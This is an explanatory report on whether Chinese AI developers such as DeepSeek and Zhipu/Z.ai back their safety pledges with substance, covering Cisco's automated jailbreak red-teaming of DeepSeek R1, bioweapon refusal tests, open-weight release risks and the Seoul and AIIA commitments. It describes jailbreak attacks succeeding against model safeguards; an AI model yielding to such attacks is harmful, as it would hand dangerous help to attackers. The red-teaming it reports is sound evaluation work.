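# Chinese AI companies' safety commitments and the charge of recklessness

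## The charge of recklessness, and how to tell substance from signal

China has several companies that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of Qwen), Moonshot (maker of Kimi) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Most of them let anyone download their strongest models. Since early 2025, American officials, rival companies and security firms have accused them of releasing these models with too little care. Over roughly the same period, Chinese companies and research institutes signed safety pledges, published risk policies and test results, and in one case held back a model's release. Observers disagree on whether these steps changed how the companies work or mainly helped them win trust.

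### The tests behind the charge

The charge took its present form within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. On 28 January, Singer (2025) warned in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that an earlier, weaker DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak and had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Looking for jailbreaks is one part of red-teaming, which is testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully.

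Three days later Cisco, an American networking company that also sells security software for AI systems, published a red-teaming result with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania. The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects from cybercrime to misinformation. For each one, a program searched for a way past the model's refusals, and human reviewers helped check the successes. The program succeeded on all 50 requests with R1, an attack success rate of 100%, and the whole assessment cost less than $50.

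Press accounts were unclear about what the team had done. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) described 50 common trick questions, but the team took 50 harmful requests and used a program to attack the model with each one. The result therefore measures how well R1's refusals hold against an attacker who keeps trying, not how often R1 refuses somebody who simply asks.

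R1's failure on all 50 requests has to be judged against the results for other models. Dyos reported that attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* put the rate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 36%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave 96% for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that, like R1, anyone can download. Those rates amount to 13, 18 and 48 of the 50 requests. Llama therefore did only two requests better than R1, and a model with a true rate of 96% would fail all 50 about one time in eight. A reader pointed out under Cisco's post that Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4o had done little better than R1. The test is good evidence that R1 had far weaker safeguards than the best American models of the day,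 but it does little to show that weak safeguards were specific to Chinese models.

Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged the model's safety. The test could not show that, because the team compared finished models and did not train any with and without those methods. It is at least as likely that DeepSeek put little work into refusals. Cisco researchers have since grown warier of single-prompt results. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, found that attacks spread over several turns of conversation ranked models differently from single prompts, and concluded that the single-prompt rate alone may not be enough to base safety decisions on.

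The accusation about weapons came from the chief executive of a competitor, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in an interview with Schneider (2025) in *ChinaTalk*, dated 5 February. Amodei said Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not say how many questions the tests included or name the models he was comparing it with. People who repeat the remark tend to leave out his next point, that the models available then were probably not "literally dangerous in this way" but might become so later that year or the next.

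Seven months later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave Congress figures for an updated version of R1, R1-0528. His written answers of 10 September 2025, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), report that Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation to the model. R1-0528 refused 4 of them, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. The gap is too wide to attribute to chance, even with so few questions, but it is narrower than the exchange in Congress implied. The representative Clark was answering had said that Claude "consistently" refuses such requests, and it refused about half of these. Anthropic found overall that DeepSeek's R1 models had no capabilities that would create materially new national security risks.

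Both Anthropic executives used these results to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and Chinese commentators noticed. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translated one WeChat writer who accepted that AI safety matters but warned against using it as a shield for "technological hegemony". Anthropic does have an interest in such controls, but that does not make the figures wrong. Amodei also told Schneider that DeepSeek would be welcome to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which suggests he was not only trying to discredit a rival.

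Clark also criticised DeepSeek for having no frontier safety framework, and that complaint has held up better than any single test. In such a framework, a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and what it then does. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with one, including firms from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. Having a framework does not prove much by itself, which is why *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the existing ones against 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Clark went too far, though, in telling Congress that DeepSeek had made no public commitment to the basics of responsible development. As Singer had reported in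 January, DeepSeek had joined a Chinese industry pledge the month before, and the pledge included red-teaming. DeepSeek later published safety tests of R1 as well, in September 2025.

The charge has continued since R1. The research group FAR.AI, in *Security Stress Test*, reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts in every field tested. US government testers have also examined DeepSeek's models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report warning that the risks are increasing as Chinese models grow more capable. Much of the report concerns American dependence on Chinese technology and the copying of American models' abilities, rather than carelessness. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open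 weight AI draws rebuke*, the report singled out Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of Chinese models. A developer could test every model scrupulously for bioweapons knowledge and still face most of these accusations, so no safety commitment could answer all of Washington's complaints.

### Why open weights sharpen it

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. When a developer publishes them for download, the model is called open-weight. Anyone with enough computing power can then run or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese.

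A company that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, close suspicious accounts, and fix weaknesses as soon as it finds them. Once the company publishes the weights, only the trained refusals remain, and a competent user can remove those with some further training. Even if R1 had blocked all 50 of Cisco's requests, it would not have stopped a determined person who had downloaded it. The most important safety decision for an open-weight developer is therefore whether to publish the weights, and the serious form of the charge is that Chinese companies published theirs without first finding out what their models could do.

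Amodei did not press this point. In the ChinaTalk interview he called the security difference between open and closed models somewhat "overblown", because he thought what matters is how powerful a model is. He argued that nobody need worry about a weak model, and that a strong one should not reach China by either theft or publication. That view was easier to hold in early 2025, when Anthropic thought DeepSeek's models added no new danger, than it is now. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skill by only four to seven months.

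Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish model weights, so they would lose something by withholding them. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, lists the attention that helps a start-up find investors and staff, the spread of Chinese technology into foreign companies' work, and a shortage of chips that makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model.

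DeepSeek itself now accepts that open weights need safety checks before release. Its risk policy, posted on its website on 3 December 2026, covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that equals or beats that one needs further analysis and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier in an area of risk, DeepSeek may publish its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient margin below its red lines, the thresholds a model must not cross. Testers must try every candidate for open release without the safeguards of DeepSeek's own service, because outsiders will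 run it without them.

Clark had complained about the absence of this kind of document. A day later, the Chinese news site 观察者网 found that the file was no longer on DeepSeek's website and had to rely on copies that users had saved (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

### What Chinese law already required

Chinese AI companies also have legal safety obligations. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to the Library of Congress (2023), an earlier draft would have required every provider to carry out the assessment.

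In practice the process is demanding. *AI Safety in China* (2025), by Concordia AI, a consultancy that follows Chinese AI policy, says it "resembles a licensing regime" because regulators get access to the model before launch and both the provincial and the national authority must approve. Companies had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year. China Services Info's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* reported that the total had passed 700 by December 2025.

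What the companies must test for is another matter. The working rules are in National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by a state standards body. It lists 31 risks:

- 8 concern violations of "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography and false information
- 9 concern discrimination
- 5 concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement
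- 7 concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation
- 2 concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. A separate bank holds questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. That bank has to cover only the risks under socialist values and discrimination. The model may also refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer, including ones about China's political system and history. The committee tells providers in a single sentence to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself, but it requires no test for these risks. It also sets no pass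 mark for resistance to jailbreaks, so a model could meet all of these requirements and still fail Cisco's test completely.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules to date. They found the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights in a non-binding framework from September 2025. The framework's remedy for those risks is essentially a call for stronger assessment.

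The 2023 rules also have a gap in scope. They apply to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China, so they cover DeepSeek's chatbot but not the release of model weights that people abroad can download. Webster argues that Beijing could stop such releases by legal or other means whenever it wanted, and infers that officials have not yet seen an unacceptable risk in them.

A Chinese company that already needs the state's approval for its chatbot has less use for a voluntary pledge as reassurance at home than an American company has, so its silence in 2024 is weaker evidence of indifference. But a pledge that only repeats the registration rules adds nothing. The pledges worth studying are about weapons, hacking, loss of control and the release of weights, because they go beyond what the law already required.

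### Signals, decoupling and five questions

Outsiders cannot see inside a company, so they have to judge how careful it is from its public actions. The economist Michael Spence showed when such evidence is informative in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, employers cannot tell able applicants from less able ones, but they can see how much schooling each has. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one 1, and each unit of schooling takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for the less able worker and half that for the able one. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, so getting *y* units raises either worker's pay by 1. The effort is equivalent to *y* for the less able worker, who therefore stays away if *y* is more than 1. It is equivalent to *y*/2 for the able worker, who therefore enrols if *y* is less than 2.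 When *y* is between 1 and 2, only able workers get the schooling, so employers can treat it as reliable evidence of ability.

A costly signal is an act that is believable because someone insincere would find it too burdensome. The burden must be greater for the insincere than for the sincere. Suppose a careful AI company and a careless one each consider delaying a model by two months for tests. Both would lose customers, but the careful company would learn whether the model is dangerous, which it values knowing. If the delay is long enough, only the careful company will accept it. Signing a general statement of principles is almost no burden to either company, so both sign and outsiders can't tell which one is careful.

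In Spence's example, schooling teaches workers nothing, yet employers still benefit from considering it. Real schooling can be a useful signal and also teach. Similarly, a safety test can both impress a foreign regulator and find a fault in the model, so a company's wish to impress someone doesn't prove that the test lacked substance.

A darker possibility is what sociologists call decoupling, in which an organisation's formal policies have little bearing on its daily work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations adopt the policies their surroundings expect because legitimacy and money depend on it. Where a policy would get in the way of the work, they let practice diverge from it, and they sustain the gap by avoiding close inspection and asking everyone to proceed on good faith. A decoupled AI company would publish a good risk policy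 but still choose its release dates by looking at its rivals'. The business reporter 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, raised this worry about DeepSeek's December policy, doubting that companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interest. Binding rules may also be hard to enforce. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of China's later national standard, opens with a note that cutthroat competition makes it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts.

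Decoupling need not last. A company may write a policy for show and then hire people to run it, who take it seriously, while journalists quote it back at the management. So the motive on the day of signing does not settle the matter, and five questions do better:

1. **Is it specific?** Nobody can break a promise to take "appropriate measures", so it costs nothing to make. A named test, a threshold and a stated consequence can embarrass the company later.
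2. **Did it cost anything?** Money, time, market share or a release forgone all count, provided that a company indifferent to safety would have refused to pay.
3. **Can outsiders check it?** Decoupling depends on the absence of inspection.
4. **Did conduct change?** The comparison is with what the company would have done anyway, including what Chinese law already obliged it to do.
5. **Do its date and audience fit an answer to critics?** A statement in English, at a foreign summit, shortly after an accusation, probably has the accusers in mind.

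The question about date and audience differs from the others because a "yes" is evidence that the company was signalling, but not that the step lacked substance.

Alder is an invented developer. In March a foreign laboratory reports that 90% of attacks on Alder's chatbot succeeded. Two weeks later Alder announces at an international summit that it will test advanced models thoroughly and act responsibly on the results. So far this promise is a signal, and a weak one, because it is vague, Alder gives up nothing by making it, and outsiders have nothing to check. Alder has not changed its conduct, and the timing is what we would expect of a response to critics.

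In June Alder adds that it will not publish the weights of any model scoring above 50% on a named biology test until a named university has repeated the test with the model's refusals removed. In October its new model scores 58%. Alder offers the model through its own website but withholds the weights for ten weeks, while a rival takes its place at the top of the download charts. The university publishes its results. The step has substance because the promise is specific, outsiders have checked it, and Alder changed how it released a model and lost its lead in downloads to keep it. The step is also a signal, since the audience is the same as in March and Alder surely hopes the foreign laboratory is watching.

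If Alder planned all along to sell access for ten weeks before releasing the weights, as a way to earn back its training costs, then the delay cost it little and the university's test is the only thing the promise changed. Outsiders can't tell whether Alder waited because of its promise or its business plan until a model crosses the threshold at a time when waiting is bad for business.

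## Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, which included a deadline. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign. The others included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

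According to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019, and the company began releasing its GLM language models in 2021. Singer ranked it third in market share among Chinese companies that sell language models to businesses.

### What the signatories promised

The commitments are short, with a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs under three headings called outcomes. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has a copy titled *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

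In the preamble, each company agreed to show how it was meeting the commitments by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The companies also endorsed good practices, including red-teaming by staff and outsiders, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly what their models can and cannot do.

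Most of the substance of the commitments is in Outcome 1. Each company agrees to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It must say how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risks below the thresholds.

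For example, METR quotes an Anthropic threshold that a model crosses if it can give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. If tests suggest that a new model can do this, Anthropic adds safeguards, such as filters that catch questions about weapons, and checks whether they work. It may deploy the model only if the safeguards work well enough, and the company itself judges whether they do.

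Outcome 2 commits each company to assign people, responsibilities and money to this work. Outcome 3 commits it to tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments and to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted that a company may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

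Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others:

| Promise | Can an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework before the summit in France | Yes. The document is either public by that date or it is not |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk and give examples | Yes, once the framework is public |
| Say how risks will stay below the thresholds, and what happens if a model reaches one | Yes for whether the company has said it, much less for whether the plan would work |
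| Assess risks before deployment | Only if the company publishes its results |
| Hold back a model whose risks stay too high | Rarely. An outsider would need the threshold, the test results and the company's reasoning |
| Assign enough staff and money | Hardly at all |
| Explain how outsiders take part | Yes, although "they do not" would be a valid answer |

Until a company publishes its safety framework, outsiders have no threshold to compare its models with and cannot tell whether it has kept its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

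The text also has gaps that matter for Chinese developers in particular. It defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company some months behind the leaders could argue that none of its models counts. It calls for protecting unreleased model weights from theft but has no provision about publishing them. Read strictly, the commitments ought to be harder for an open-weight developer to meet, because few safeguards remain effective once a model has been downloaded. But the drafters did not spell this out, and a company could easily overlook it.

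No organisation is responsible for checking compliance with the commitments, and there is no penalty for failing to meet them. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, and a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had voluntarily agreed to let a British government institute test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so.

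### One Chinese signatory, then three

Singer reports that the organisers approached other Chinese companies besides Zhipu before the summit, once they saw that the commitments would mean much less without companies from the second-largest AI power. He thinks the companies that did not take part did not necessarily lack interest, but he does not name them or give their reasons.

The foreign venue may have deterred other Chinese companies more than the promises did. Seven months after Seoul, DeepSeek joined the Chinese industry pledge, which has similar wording, and Singer argues that Beijing generally wants ideas about governance to have visibly Chinese roots. This explanation is an inference, and it leaves open why Zhipu signed.

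The British government's official list of signatories, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one update, on 7 February 2025, when officials added more organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in MiniMax, which makes chatbots that play characters and models that handle several kinds of media. 01.AI, founded by the former Google and Microsoft executive Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. The additions brought the list to 20 companies, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba had still not signed when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, checked in November 2025.

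MiniMax and 01.AI signed on the Friday before the Paris summit opened, three days before the document's only dated promise fell due. Nvidia and Magic signed the same day, and the approaching summit explains the date well enough for all four. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed a week after Cisco published its test of DeepSeek's R1, so they could have been responding to the accusations against Chinese developers, but Nvidia and Magic faced no such accusations.

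### The framework that did not appear

Z.ai's account of its safety framework changed between 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute grades companies for its safety index using public documents and a questionnaire it sends to each company. In July 2025 only OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai answered the questionnaire, out of seven companies being graded, according to the institute's records. When asked about its safety framework, Z.ai ticked ["Published & Implementation in progress"], according to the institute's copy of its answers.

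Nobody outside the company seems to have found that document. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Zhipu as a signatory without a published framework. In the late-2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the table on the Seoul commitments repeated Z.ai's claim, but the table on risk governance had "No safety framework publicly found" for Z.ai (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The main report advised Z.ai to make its full framework public, which suggests that the reviewers thought it had one internally.

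Z.ai's answer to the same question in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, is "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", so its 2025 answer was wrong. This was probably an honest mistake, perhaps a confusion between an internal document and a public one, since such a false claim is easy to expose and Z.ai later corrected it. By that date the framework was almost 16 months late. No framework from Z.ai has been found since, so as far as outsiders can tell, it has not kept the Seoul promise that is easiest to check.

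Z.ai has handled its plan for existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or its control of its own future, in much the same way. In July 2025 it said it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) safe and controllable, but would not publish it because its models had not reached that level. In December the Institute reported that Z.ai had indicated it was developing an existential-risk plan, and counted this as a promising sign. In 2026 Z.ai again said it had an internal plan, this time explaining that it had not published it because the field was uncertain. Neither reason is convincing, because a plan for AGI is most useful before AGI exists and the field will probably stay uncertain for as long as the plan matters. OpenAI has published its general approach despite the same uncertainty, although the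 Institute found no explicit strategy for controlling AGI at any of the nine companies it graded in 2026.

Z.ai declined to describe its safety teams in July 2025. Later that year it reported 20 to 30 technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, and in 2026 it reported "10+" in a single Safety Center. The two figures may cover different groups, so the lower one does not prove that the company cut its safety work. But the questionnaire asks companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, and in 2026 Z.ai listed only product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

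Z.ai looks better on handling emergencies and regulators. It said in 2025 that it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this, and in 2026 it added that it had held a live emergency drill. It also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. OpenAI and xAI said in July 2025 that they had no such policy. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to share with their home governments what they cannot publish, so on this point Z.ai claims to do more than two American signatories.

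A notification policy of that kind requires a threshold, however, and Z.ai has not made its threshold public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights in August 2026 for safety tests because the model had become better at hacking. Outsiders had no stated threshold to compare that decision with.

### How the other signatories did

The Paris deadline did prompt companies to publish safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. If the total was 12, no more than five companies had one when the year began. METR had already counted 12 in March, so at least seven companies probably published theirs within about three months, around the summit. Some may have missed the deadline by days or weeks, and xAI first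 published only a draft, which it replaced with a formal version in August.

METR's December 2025 list of companies with frameworks for severe AI risks had twelve names, all Seoul signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, but METR counted neither. Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the American company Inflection, France's Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published nothing of the kind.

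None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, compared with 12 of the 17 others. If nationality made no difference, the chance that all three would be non-publishers was only about one in twenty. That is suggestive, but three companies is a very small sample. The failing is also not peculiar to China, as Mistral, the leading European developer, still had no framework in mid-2026. Nor is a small staff much of an excuse, since Magic, a start-up, published one.

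The twelve frameworks also differ in how much of the Seoul text they cover. METR found that nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. By that measure, 6 of the 20 signatories had written the core of Outcome 1 into their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* was harsher. It calculated that a company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 54%, three times the median, and judged the existing commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them.

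Some of those six have since weakened the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute traced the changes in its 2026 index:

- Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The 2026 version makes any delay depend partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors.
- Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold, then that its response "may involve" doing so, and then dropped the commitment.
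- Meta replaced "Stop" at its highest risk level with "Develop with Mitigations".
- OpenAI still says it would halt at its highest threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without them.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the index as showing a retreat across the industry. Z.ai never published a position it could retreat from, but this does not make its record better than Anthropic's. Reviewers could criticise Anthropic's retreat only because they could compare its old text with the new one, and allowing that comparison is much of the purpose of publishing a framework.

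The comparison also becomes less fair after 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for similar documents. American companies therefore have legal reasons to keep their frameworks current, regardless of what they promised in Seoul. Chinese law, as the registration rules show, has mainly required companies to report to the authorities. Z.ai's practice fits that system. The company says it would tell a regulator about a dangerous model, but it has published little about how it would recognise one.

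### Why Zhipu signed

Zhipu signed eight months before DeepSeek's R1 made the safety of Chinese models a prominent complaint in Washington, so it cannot have been responding to that complaint. But it surely knew that Western governments would be the main audience at Seoul.

The best-supported motive for Zhipu's signing is that it wanted standing with governments. The two governments that staged the announcement plainly valued having a Chinese company on the list. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), mentions Zhipu ahead of the alphabetical list and calls the agreement a "world-first" because of its geographical spread. Zhipu took little risk at home, since China had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park six months earlier. This evidence shows that Zhipu stood to gain recognition by signing, but not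 that it signed for that reason.

There is also some evidence that Zhipu's concern is real. In the press release, its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called it "imperative" to develop safety measures that align AI with human values. Such statements are easy to make, so this is weak evidence. The questionnaires are better evidence. Z.ai and OpenAI are the only companies that answered all three rounds between July 2025 and mid-2026, while DeepSeek and Alibaba answered none. Z.ai voluntarily told a foreign non-profit that it had no framework, which was an unflattering admission. A company that wanted only good publicity could have declined to answer, as several did. But a company might also answer to protect its reputation among foreign safety researchers, so the responses don't clearly show whether Z.ai was motivated by safety or reputation.

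The idea that Zhipu signed to win foreign customers is conjecture. It sold to businesses, and some buyers may like to see such a pledge, but there is no public evidence that any customer asked for it. There is also no public evidence that investors did. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, too long after Seoul to show that it signed to attract them. If Zhipu hoped that signing would protect it from the US government, signing did not work. The US put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025, less than a month before its safety framework was due.

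## The Chinese industry pledge of December 2024 and what its signatories disclosed

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The signatories included Zhipu, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the AIIA commitments as the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken. Like the Seoul commitments, they are voluntary and carry no penalty.

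### An alliance close to the ministry

The government helped create the alliance. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) traced it to October 2017, when a group of institutions led by four government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, set it up to help carry out the state's AI development plan. In March 2020, 511 of its 567 listed members were companies, but state-owned companies and government members made up nearly half of the top tier, compared with 9% of the ordinary members. The alliance also steered public money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received a prize, research subsidies and an investment from a state-backed fund, worth about $4 million in all.

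The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the same ministry, drafted the pledge and published it through the alliance, according to CAICT's AI safety governance report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), released in January 2026. CAICT is also the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general, according to CAICT's announcement of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association's (CnAISDA) revision of the pledge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains that CAICT also has a central role in setting China's AI standards and testing models.

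A company that refused to sign would have turned down CAICT, which helps write its industry's standards and rates its products. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than Zhipu's at Seoul, where most Chinese companies stayed away. But CAICT's role also gives it leverage over the signatories that nobody has over the companies that signed in Seoul, and CAICT used it. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked signatories to describe by 15 March 2025 how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used in safety tests. CAICT also referred them to the frontier safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk.

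### Who signed

The English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists the signatories by translated company names, and several are hard to recognise. "DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, whose Chinese name means roughly that. "Zero One Everything" is 01.AI, and Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax. Under their usual names, the 17 are:

- **Large technology companies:** Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance
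- **Start-ups that build language models:** 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu
- **Older AI specialists:** Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime
- **State-owned telecoms operators:** China Mobile and China Telecom
- **A security software company:** 360

Moonshot is the most obvious absence from the list of signatories. All three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments are on it. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese pledge first and the Seoul commitments about six weeks later, so at least these two did not treat the domestic pledge as a substitute for the foreign one.

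### The six commitments beside Seoul

The six AIIA commitments fit on about a page, with one short paragraph each on safety teams and risk management, model testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency, and research. The table compares them with the Seoul text.

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | A named head of AI safety and specialised teams | Assigned responsibilities, staff and money |
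| Risk assessment | Throughout development and deployment | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Limits | "Realistic safety risk baselines", which each company sets | Thresholds for intolerable severe risks, with reasons and examples |
| If risks stay too high | Only "processes and measures" for mitigation | No development or deployment |
| Tests | Red-teaming before a release or update, and reliability checks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders |
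| Training and user data | Defences against planted bad data, encryption, access controls | No equivalent |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, regular attempts to break into the company's own systems, an emergency plan | Protection of unreleased model weights |
| Open source | "Appropriate safety measures" | No provision on publishing weights |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Report abilities and limits, and publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
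| Outside scrutiny | "Oversight of all stakeholders", with no procedure | Explain how outsiders take part, if they do |
| Research | Study the risks of new uses such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Give priority to research on risks to society |

The Chinese text has more promises about data and infrastructure. These are worthwhile, and a breach of user data is much more likely than an AI-assisted biological attack. But they are routine work for a security department, and Chinese data law already covered some of the same issues.

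The line on open source is more interesting because it addresses a problem that the Seoul drafters left out, and several of the Chinese signatories publish their weights. But it promises only to take appropriate measures. A developer could meet it by attaching a licence that forbids harmful use, and it does not require developers to find out before release what other people could do with the model after removing its refusals.

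A "baseline" is usually a minimum standard that a product has to meet, whereas a Seoul threshold marks a level of danger that a model must not pass. CAICT seems to have understood the difference in its report of January 2026. Its example of a company setting red lines and minimum standards is Alibaba, whose compliance points concern personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, CAICT advises companies to decide how much risk they will accept, and its example is OpenAI, which sorts its models into four levels of risk. The report gives no Chinese example for frontier risks.

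The Chinese text contains no promise to stop. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, had drawn attention to that promise in the Seoul commitments, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*.

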